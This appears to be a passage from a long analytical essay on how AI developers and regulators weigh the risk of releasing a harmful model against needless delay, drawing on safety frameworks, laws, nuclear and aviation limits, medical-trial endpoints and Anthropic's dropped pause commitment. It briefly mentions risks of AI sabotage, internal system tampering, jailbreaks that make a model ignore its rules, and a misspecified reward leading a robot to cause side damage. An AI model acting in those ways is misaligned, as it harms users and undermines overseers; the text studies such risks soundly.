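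The calculation depends on the unit, however. She could instead fix the loss from a bad release at 1, which makes the loss from a needless delay either 1/50 or 1/1,000. The average loss from a delay is then 0.0105, so the ratio is about 95 and she should choose test A. Her probabilities and the two ratios she is considering haven't changed. The same problem of scale arose when a board averaged its members' losses. Marklund and colleagues avoid it because their distribution is over complete reward functions, whose relative scale is already part of the model.

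How much people must learn about their own preferences depends on what they will use them for. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three researchers measure how many bits of information about her preferences a designer must provide to give an AI agent an objective. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer provides an impractically large amount. Such an agent can search a vast number of plans and find one that scores well but that the designer would hate. By contrast, a board choosing among the four rules in the two-test example needs at most two bits, enough to place its loss ratio in one of four ranges, and can remain unsure about almost everything else it values.

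Specification uncertainty reasonably describes a single person who hasn't thought something through, but it fits a divided board less well. If one director would still have a ratio of 100 after years of reflection and another would still have a ratio of 10,000, there is no single reward function for the board to be uncertain about. Giving each ratio a probability of 50% would then just give the two directors equal votes.

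## What losses do current AI safety rules imply?

A board that can't agree on a loss ratio may still agree on a rule, for example never to release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Such a rule sets how much risk of a bad release the company will accept to avoid a needless delay, although it doesn't mention losses. An outsider can work backwards from it to a loss ratio, much as doctors do with a patient's threshold for a biopsy. Applying the same method to the many safety rules that AI companies and governments have written in the last few years shows how much of a loss function those rules contain.

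### Working backwards from a limit

Earlier, the formula p* = 1/(1 + L) turned a loss ratio L into p*, the highest probability of danger at which a developer should release a model. To go the other way, let D be the loss from a bad release and C the loss from a needless delay. The loss ratio is then

D/C = (1 − p*)/p*.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore implies a loss ratio of 9,999, or about 10,000. Anyone who knows one of the losses in money can also work out the other. If the harm is $1 billion and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the developer values avoiding a needless delay at $1 billion divided by 999, or about $1 million. If the delay would really cost $100 million, the same limit makes sense only if the harm is about $100 billion. (These figures are illustrations and don't come from any company's rules.)

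The inference can go wrong if, for example, the developer has a third option, which is to restrict the model to vetted users. With the losses used earlier for that option, release was best below a probability of about 0.44%. Someone who saw only that limit would infer a loss ratio of about 225. The ratio in the table was 100, and the two differ because the limit came from comparing release with restriction, not with delay.

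A developer that distrusts its own estimates may also set its limit below the risk it would actually accept. If it would accept a true probability of 1% but fears that its safety team's estimates are ten times too low, it might refuse to release any model with an estimated probability above 0.1%. An outsider would infer a ratio of 999 when the developer's real ratio is 99. The developer also may not have weighed the losses at all. It might have copied the limit from another industry, or decided that nobody should face a danger they haven't consented to.

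### What the companies have written down

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The companies have mostly chosen abilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This states one loss fairly clearly, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is unclear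 what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. OpenAI also requires safeguards for models at the High level. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the framework is not much of a commitment because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that these safeguards work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and one for AI that automates research. Parts of the policy are precise. For example, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The policy describes losses more vaguely. It defines catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and its threshold for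 novel weapons refers to consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19. To meet the policy's recommended standard, a developer needs a "strong argument" that, for instance, users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't attach a probability to either phrase.

The policy also requires Anthropic to explain in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. So the company has to compare the two losses, but it doesn't have to publish how much weight it gives each. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states many of its conclusions in words such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment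 for internal system tampering* (2026).

Anthropic kept using its models, so it presumably found a "low" risk acceptable. If "low" means 1%, this implies that Anthropic's loss ratio is at most 99, but if it means 0.01%, the ratio could be as high as 9,999.

A decision to hold a model back gives a lower bound on the loss ratio. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. If the danger were fixed, someone who knew the probability of harm that the company had in mind, p, could conclude that its loss ratio was at least (1 − p)/p. But the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with a set chance of disaster,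 because developers can change the chance by what they do. If a pause makes the next release safer, the company may want one even if its loss ratio is fairly low.

Google DeepMind's framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. In the version Stelling and colleagues assessed, these levels correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the framework defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". Google DeepMind says it has no criteria for how much risk to accept from models that might pursue aims of their own.

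### What the laws and the EU code add

Company frameworks have served as a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The laws give more figures for harm than most of the frameworks do, but no more for probability.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, which was later amended, set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Neither definition gives a number for how likely the harm must be.

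The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring both numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", but also offers, as an example, a percentage range multiplied by a range of damage in euros. The code leaves the figures to the company, which must also add a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests fail to bring out its full abilities, or users get round the safeguards.

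| Rule | Dangerous states | Size of the harm | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two levels of ability in three areas | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Anthropic | Four thresholds | In words, with one comparison to Covid-19 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels in several areas | "Severe harm", with no definition | None |
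| EU code | Four named risks, plus any the company identifies | The company's own estimate | The company's own criteria |
| SB 53 | Named kinds of incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Material" |
| RAISE Act (June 2025) | Named kinds of incident | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None |

None of these rules gives a number for the loss from a needless delay. An outsider therefore has at most one of the three numbers in the formula and can't calculate a loss ratio from any of the rules.

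However, we can work out how some of these rules trade lives against money. If 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage are equally serious, each casualty is equivalent to $20 million. The New York figures imply $10 million, as does xAI's framework, which sets its threshold at a hundred deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI's definition implies about $100 million. Most of these figures are fairly close to the $10 million at which US agencies value a life. The people who wrote the rules might object that they only wanted to catch every serious incident and never meant to set a price. That seems fair, especially as some of the definitions count a serious injury the same as a death.

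Stelling and colleagues report that SB 53 also lets California fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine equals the expected damage from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster. A company that cared only about fines would have little reason to avoid larger risks. It could also make fines less likely by promising less in its framework.

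### When a rival would release a similar model anyway

In the release table, delaying a dangerous model has a loss of 0. This is wrong if another company would release an equally dangerous model regardless. Suppose there is a 90% chance of this. Delaying a dangerous model then has an expected loss of 900, so releasing it adds only 100, and the limit for release becomes

p* = 10/110, or about 9%.

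The developer still thinks a disaster has a loss of 1,000, and its loss ratio in the table is 100. But an outsider who saw it release models with an 8% chance of danger would conclude that the ratio was no more than about 11.

Some companies make their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic makes some of its promises conditional because, it argues, if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until there is a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost,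 Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The argument is reasonable for one company, but it works badly if every company uses it. With the figures above, several developers might each release a model with an 8% chance of danger because each expects the others to do so, even though all would prefer a 1% limit for everyone. Koessler and colleagues warn of this. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies measure the extra risk from a release against different baselines, such as their own previous model, a competitor's model or human performance. Each release can then appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, and its board and an independent trust must approve the report if the comparison with rivals played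 a major role in the decision.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

All three company frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Koessler and colleagues compare these with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm directly. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

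Their main argument for risk thresholds is that society cares about harm, and an ability is only a proxy for it. A model might be able to help people build a weapon and still do little damage, because few people want to build one or because other defences would stop them. Companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a disaster, and less often how likely that is, so some thresholds may be too strict.

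Risk thresholds, unlike capability thresholds alone, also allow comparisons between dangers. Suppose a company's rules in effect allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cyberattack that kills a thousand people, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of an equally deadly biological attack. The implied loss ratios are about 1,000 and 100,000. Unless the company has some reason to treat the deaths differently, it could save more lives by moving some of its safety staff from biology to cybersecurity.

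The other arguments for a limit on risk are practical. A company that has set a limit can't as easily ignore an estimate above it, or decide after seeing the estimate that the risk is acceptable. The company can also choose the cheapest way of meeting the limit, whereas a rule that lists particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

One argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model can exploit this uncertainty to produce a low estimate. A general-purpose model also has many indirect effects, so someone has to decide which ones to include. Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide how much a life is worth, how much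 future generations matter and how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues don't accept the need for these value judgements as a reason to avoid thresholds, because companies already make such judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

They recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would reach that limit. It would rely mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions. The risk threshold should inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve.

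This division of labour depends on abilities being easier to measure than risks, and that may be changing. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Capability thresholds are harder to apply when a model is close to them, which is also when they matter most.

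### Why nuclear power and aviation have numbers

Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on risk for decades. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

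If such a failure kills 150 people and a life is worth $10 million, the harm is $1.5 billion, and applying the formula to the aviation limit implies that an hour of flying is worth $1.50 for the whole plane. Passengers pay far more than that, so the limit can't come from weighing flying against staying at home. When an aircraft design misses the target, the manufacturer adds a backup system and tries again, so the limit probably reflects the level of safety that engineers can achieve at a reasonable price. A strict limit for AI might similarly show that safeguards were cheap, and not that the regulator cared little about AI's benefits.

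Some limits do imply a loss function, or at least its shape. Dutch nuclear rules limit the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 1 in 100,000 divided by N². The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths (N = 1) and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths (N = 100). If the regulator accepts the same expected loss from accidents of every size, it is treating 1,000 deaths in one accident as 10,000 times as bad as 10 deaths, although only 100 times as many people die. A single exponent in the Dutch rule captures this aversion to large disasters, which Jones's models couldn't represent.

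Regulators that set numerical limits on risk still disagree about what those limits should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. They found that most regulators had copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few had systematically worked out what level of risk the benefits justified.

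Long accident records help these industries set limits, but they can't directly support the smallest ones. To show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in a billion flight-hours, an aircraft type would have to fly about 3 billion hours without one. Engineers instead calculate such figures from the failure rates of the parts, which they can do before any accident happens. Ziosi and colleagues describe how nuclear analysts use fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, together with event trees, which trace the possible results of an initial failure. For example, if a reactor loses cooling only when two independent pumps fail, and each fails once in 1,000 times, both will fail once in a million times.

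The method works because the pumps are standard parts with known failure rates. A frontier model has no such parts, and an attacker who fails at one step can try another route, so the steps aren't independent. Regulators in older industries also had time to learn from accidents. Stelling and colleagues think this may be impossible with AI if the first serious accident is irreversible or worldwide.

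Nuclear and aviation regulators have two other advantages that have less to do with engineering. They specify exactly what a limit covers, such as one reactor for one year or people living within a mile of a plant. They also set the limit themselves, so a company can't choose one that suits its next product. AI regulators could copy both, though a limit for AI might have to cover the whole world because a model can have users anywhere.

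### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues measured how far AI companies are from these practices by scoring the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from older high-risk industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, and the four areas counted equally. Scores on each criterion ran from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

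Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and the lowest score was 8%. No company stated a risk tolerance that combined probability with severity, and almost none had sought outside guidance on what its tolerance should be. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

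The analysts also calculated that a hypothetical company matching the best practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a tolerance. Most companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying competitors, but they have much less to copy when deciding how much risk to accept. This suggests that reluctance isn't the only reason the numbers are missing.

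The scores measure what a document contains, not how well the company carries it out or how sensible its thresholds are. The analysts chose the weights, and another assessment with a broader scope gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% here. They also scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. These limits have little effect on the finding about tolerance, because a reader can check whether a framework contains a probability without judging the framework's quality.

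Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the wider field in 2026 and reached similar conclusions about criteria for accepting risk. Because companies use a model's abilities as a proxy for harm, they find it hard to show that their safeguards are strong enough for any particular accident. Some companies treat a threshold as a signal to stop, and others as a signal to add safeguards. Companies also often leave out the safety margin that the EU code requires.

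The review also describes the problem of adding risks together. Suppose a model has five independent dangers, each with a probability of 0.8%, and the developer's limit is 1%. The model passes all five checks, but the chance that at least one danger is real is about 3.9%. If each would cause a loss of 1,000, the developer should clearly delay. US regulators of rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Company frameworks for AI mostly assess each risk separately, and it is often unclear whether or how they combine the results.

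Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with so much uncertainty, because it struggles with harms that are hard to measure, and they don't conclude that companies should write down a full loss function. They mention robust decision making as one alternative but note that such techniques remain largely untested for frontier AI.

### Estimating AI harm from expert judgement

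A limit on risk is useful only if someone can estimate the risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method for doing so that Malcolm Murray and others proposed in 2025. Analysts choose a few representative scenarios, such as criminals using AI to attack small firms with ransomware, and break each one into steps. In the ransomware scenario, these include collecting email addresses, writing the malware and composing convincing messages. The analysts estimate how often each step would succeed without AI, use a model's benchmark scores to judge how much the model would help, and combine the results statistically. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

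Where records are missing, the analysts may have to ask experts, and small disagreements between experts can then multiply. Koessler and colleagues mention dividing a biological attack into five stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon, and asking different people about each. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the chance of such an attack succeeding without AI is 1 in 10,000 a year. The experts agree that a new model would make success more likely at every stage, but some think 1.1 times as likely and others think twice as likely.

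| Effect at each stage | Effect on the whole attack | Added probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 0.6 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 times | 7.6 times | 6.6 in 10,000 |
| 2 times | 32 times | 31 in 10,000 |

The experts differ by less than a factor of two at each stage, but by a factor of about 50 overall. If the limit on added risk is 10 in 10,000, the model can be released under the low and middle estimates but not under the high one. Dividing the attack into stages still helps, because the experts can see where they disagree and someone may be able to test that stage. A company would also find it harder to produce the answer it wants, since no single assessor controls the total. But a developer that reports only the middle estimate would mislead readers about how safely the model is below the limit.

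### Does a threshold avoid the need for a loss function?

A defender of thresholds could argue that people often agree on a limit without agreeing on the reasons for it. Board members with loss ratios of 20 and 150 chose the same test in the previous section, and members who disagree far more might still sign the same safety policy. One might support it because a catastrophe would be terrible, another because a delay would do little harm, and a third because the public never consented to the danger. If they had to agree on a loss function first, they might end up with no policy.

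By contrast, Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't state how much risk it will accept still sets a level implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders find this level hard to examine. On this view, a threshold hides the need for a loss function without removing it.

This criticism is largely right when the rule is a numerical limit on a choice between two actions. Even if nobody on the board had a loss ratio in mind, the company will behave like a developer with a ratio of (1 − p*)/p*. The people who would bear the harm can reasonably ask whether they accept that ratio.

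It is less convincing for capability thresholds, which companies mostly use. Suppose the rule is to hold back any model that can help a novice make a pathogen. One director has a loss ratio of 100 and thinks releasing such a model has a 1 in 50 chance of causing disaster. Another has a ratio of 10,000 and puts the chance at 1 in 5,000. Both should support the rule, so it doesn't imply a single loss ratio. But their agreement depends on their different estimates of the danger. If a study convinced both of them that the chance was 1 in 1,000, the first director should want to drop the rule and the second should want to keep it.

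## Should the loss be fixed before the evidence arrives or revised afterwards?

A director who wants to drop a safety rule after seeing new evidence may have a good reason, or may just want the release. Suppose a board decides that a bad release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, which means it should release a model only if the probability of danger is below about 1%. If its safety team estimates the probability at 3%, the board should delay. But if the board can then lower the ratio to 30, the limit rises to 1 in 31, or about 3.2%, and it can release the model. Whatever the probability of danger, short of certainty, some ratio will permit release, so a loss function chosen after the board sees the results doesn't constrain it.

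In the standard theory, the board shouldn't need to revise its losses after seeing test results. The results are evidence about which state is true, so they should change the probabilities and leave the losses alone. If a developer changes its losses when a test comes back, either the table was missing something or the developer didn't like the answer.

### How medical trials handle the problem

Before a medical trial begins, researchers are supposed to name a primary endpoint, the outcome by which they will judge the treatment. This is a bit like choosing a loss function, because it settles which outcomes count. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, explains that researchers who choose later can look through several outcomes and report the one that favours the treatment. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one outcome, and researchers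 can pick from five unrelated outcomes, the chance that it looks effective on at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The endpoint also has to be precise. A plan that names only "CD4 count", a measure of immune function, could mean the count after 24 weeks, the change since the start, or whether the count doubled. A promise not to release "dangerous" models is at least as ambiguous.

Researchers often break the rule. Evans cites a comparison of 102 Danish trials with their original plans, which found that 62% of the trials had changed, added or dropped a primary endpoint. The publication also differed from the plan in 40% of 48 Canadian trials.

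Keeping to the rule can do harm too. The Physicians' Health Study stopped early because aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce deaths, the study's primary endpoint. Aspirin did seem to prevent heart attacks, but the US Food and Drug Administration didn't approve it for that purpose because the researchers hadn't named heart attacks as the primary endpoint beforehand.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

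Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. This worked like a loss fixed in advance, because once a model had crossed a threshold, no commercial benefit would make up for missing safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its competitors don't.

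Anthropic's main argument, described in the previous section, is that a careful company that pauses alone may let the least careful companies set the pace. It also gave three more specific reasons. First, the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve.

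Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gives another reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the old rule distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which could have been extremely damaging. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

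A serious problem with fixing the loss first is that a board can still get the decision it wants by changing the probability estimate. If release requires a probability of at most 1% and the safety team estimates 1.2%, everyone who wants the release has a reason to look for a flaw in the estimate. Medical trials reduce this temptation by hiding the results from the people running the trial, but a company can't easily hide its own model from its staff.

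Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he has very little confidence that he could specify them in advance. They depend on the political situation and on what evidence other people would find convincing. He has a private document about which circumstances would call for a pause. If he gave a dated copy to an outside body, people could later check whether his reasons had changed, and Anthropic wouldn't be bound to anything.

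Critics object less to the new policy than to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with honesty but argues that people had relied on its commitments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking its word. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment.

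Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that "anytime" is a poor description of a change he had been pushing for since February 2025. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. GovAI's reviewers were rather negative about the change at first and became more positive. They think dropping the commitment openly was better than keeping it and either falling behind or using an escape clause. They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks.

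The company also has a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion in its public offering on 19 November 2026. This explains why outsiders would rather see the limits before the results, though it doesn't show that the company's reasons are bad.

### Telling a missing state from an unwelcome result

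A ban on all revision would be a mistake, because a board can learn of states of the world that it hadn't listed. Suppose that in January it sets a loss of 1,000 for releasing a dangerous model and 10 for needlessly delaying a safe one, and an epidemic begins in June. The model under review would speed up the search for a treatment, so the loss from a needless delay rises to 200. The highest chance of danger at which the board should release the model then rises from about 1% to 200/1,200, or about 17%. If the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the board should now release it, but the January losses would require the board to delay it.

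A board that already wanted to release the model could use the epidemic as a pretext for revising the loss function. To judge similar changes in medical trials, Evans proposes asking where the new information came from, whether anyone had looked at the trial's own data, and who made the decision.

The heart drug trial CAPRICORN does fairly well on these questions. According to *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, its primary endpoint was originally death from any cause. The monitoring committee saw that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would be too small to detect a difference. The steering committee then put most of the statistical weight on a broader endpoint, deaths or hospital admissions for heart problems, and set a much stricter standard for deaths alone. It based the change on the overall death rate, which doesn't directly show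 whether the drug works, though Evans warns that even overall figures can give hints. The change worked against the committee, because the final death rates, 12% on the drug and 15% on placebo, would have met the original standard but missed the new one.

The same review describes a leukaemia trial that switched its primary endpoint after the response rate in one of the two treatment groups turned out to be low. The reason for the switch came directly from the comparison the trial was meant to make, so it deserves much more suspicion.

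Researchers can also write down in advance what would justify a change. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* criticises a seven-year heart disease trial that broadened its primary endpoint 11 months before its expected completion. The 2012 protocol allowed an independent panel to do this if too few patients had heart attacks or died. But the full protocol became public only in February 2018, a month after the change, so nobody outside the trial could have known about the rule beforehand.

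The table adapts these ideas to a board that revises its losses. The first three rows come from Evans's questions. The fourth follows from Karni and Vierø's theory, in which the old losses carry over when someone discovers a new possibility. The last is a simple consistency check.

| | Signs of a missing state | Signs of an unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the new information | Events outside the model's tests | The model's own test results |
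| What the deciders have seen | Not the results | The results |
| Who decides | People with no stake in the release | People who want the release |
| What changes in the table | It gains a state | An old number moves |
| Past decisions | The new table would change some of them too | Only the current decision changes |

None of these signs is conclusive. A test might reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, and the board should add it to the table at once. The signs are most useful when a revision makes release easier.

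By these standards, Anthropic's change is a mixed case. The "zone of ambiguity", where nobody can show whether the risk is low or high, looks like a missing state. Karnofsky says it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. Rivals' behaviour was not a missing state, because version 2 of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. As thezvi points out, Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds first.

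The timing looks worse. In February, Anthropic said it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. Two weeks later, the company dropped that threshold in version 3.0 and kept one close to the higher. It has clarified the remaining threshold twice since, in April and July, each time choosing the reading that is harder for a model to meet. In July, it specified that a model doesn't cross the threshold if its contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes. On the other hand, Karnofsky had started pushing for the rewrite a year earlier, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model even though it had concluded that the model was below the old threshold.

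Anthropic does best on documentation. It published its reasons and logs every change, much as *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends. It does worst on who decides, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and its board approves them after consulting an independent trust. Evans thinks that even a trial's own sponsors may be unsuitable to decide on changes to it.

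Evans also describes a compromise for very large trials, in which researchers use the first stage to choose an endpoint and then test it only on data from the second. A board could apply a revised loss function only from the next model onwards. It would sometimes have to make one decision with an outdated table, as in the epidemic, but it would have much less reason to revise the table to suit a particular release. Revisions towards caution could take effect immediately, since the board can end a delay but may not be able to undo a release.

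### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They found that even someone who doesn't mind risk should be more reluctant to develop it if she expects to learn more later. Claude Henry similarly showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) that people choose the irreversible option too often when they replace each uncertain outcome with its average and ignore what they will learn.

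In the release example, releasing a model with a 0.5% probability of danger has an expected loss of 5, about half that of delaying it. But suppose the developer can first run another round of tests, which costs 2 whatever the state, and cancel the release if the tests expose a danger. Let q be the probability that the tests expose a dangerous model, and suppose they never fail an acceptable one. The expected loss is then

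2 + 5 × (1 − q),

which is less than 5 if q is above 0.4. With a q of 0.8, the total is 3, so the chance to learn before releasing saves 2. With a q of zero, waiting only adds 2. A pause is worth nothing in this calculation if nobody learns anything from it.

The break-even value of q is the loss from running the tests divided by the expected loss from release, which is 2/5, or 0.4. The developer therefore needs only the product of the probability of danger and the harm, not a separate figure for each. If the tests raise no false alarms, it doesn't need the loss from a long delay either. If they fail 10% of acceptable models, needless delays add about 1 to the expected loss, and the break-even value rises to about 0.6.

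The developer does need to know that release would otherwise be the better choice. A board member who enters 100,000 for a bad release has an expected loss of 500 from release and would rather delay. For her, testing is better than delay only if q is above about 98%. So she and the member who entered 1,000 in the first section would still disagree about most tests.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can't undo the release. Suppose it hosts the model on its own servers and could withdraw it in time to prevent 80% of the harm. The expected loss from release then falls from 5 to 1, so accepting a loss of 2 to avoid it makes no sense. The developer can't withdraw published weights, so more testing may be worthwhile before publishing them, even if it could reasonably release the same model on its own servers straight away.

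Rivals can reduce the value of waiting in two ways. A rival might release a model with the same danger during the extra round, in which case exposing the danger prevents nothing. If the probability of this is r, testing is worthwhile only if

5 × q × (1 − r) > 2.

When r is 50%, q has to be above 0.8, and no test is good enough once r is above 60%. Waiting might also encourage a less careful rival. If waiting adds 10 percentage points to the probability that the rival releases a model with a 2% chance of danger, the expected loss rises by 2, and q again has to be above 0.8.

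Anthropic's case against pausing alone amounts to the claim that these effects are large. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. But the effects are hard for outsiders to check, and thezvi expects companies to use their rivals as an excuse for going ahead whatever the risk. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a significant cost. It is too early to tell whether the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November 2026 will be such a case.

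### Assigning the right to decide

If nobody can write down in advance when to pause, people can still agree on who will decide. Economists have studied this solution in business contracts, which rarely cover everything that might happen. (Maskin and Tirole's alternative, a contract about payoffs, requires the parties to foresee those payoffs.)

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out the theory in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), which defines ownership of an asset as the right to decide how to use it whenever the contract doesn't specify this. Suppose a hospital uses a developer's diagnostic model and could add 5 to the value of the service by spending 3 on staff training. Later a new type of scanner appears that the contract doesn't cover. If the developer owns the model, it can refuse to adapt the model to the scanner unless the hospital hands over half of the 5. The hospital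 foresees this and doesn't train its staff, since it would spend 3 to gain 2.5. If the hospital owns the model, it keeps the whole 5 and so trains its staff, but the developer has less reason to spend money on improving the model. The right to decide should therefore go to the side whose efforts matter more, counting only efforts that no contract can specify.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this theory to AI systems. A reward function, which tells an AI system how good each action is in each state, is a loss function with the sign reversed. They argue that mistakes in reward functions, like gaps in contracts, are routine and largely unavoidable because designers can't think of every state. In one of their examples, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase that the reward function doesn't mention. A human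 worker whose contract also left out the vase would walk around it, because law and custom supply the missing terms. They conclude that AI systems will also need some way to consult such norms.

They also warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. Karnofsky suspects that something similar happened at Anthropic. The company's old policy led to a large effort to stop thieves from copying model weights, and he worries that it spent too little on ordinary security as a result.

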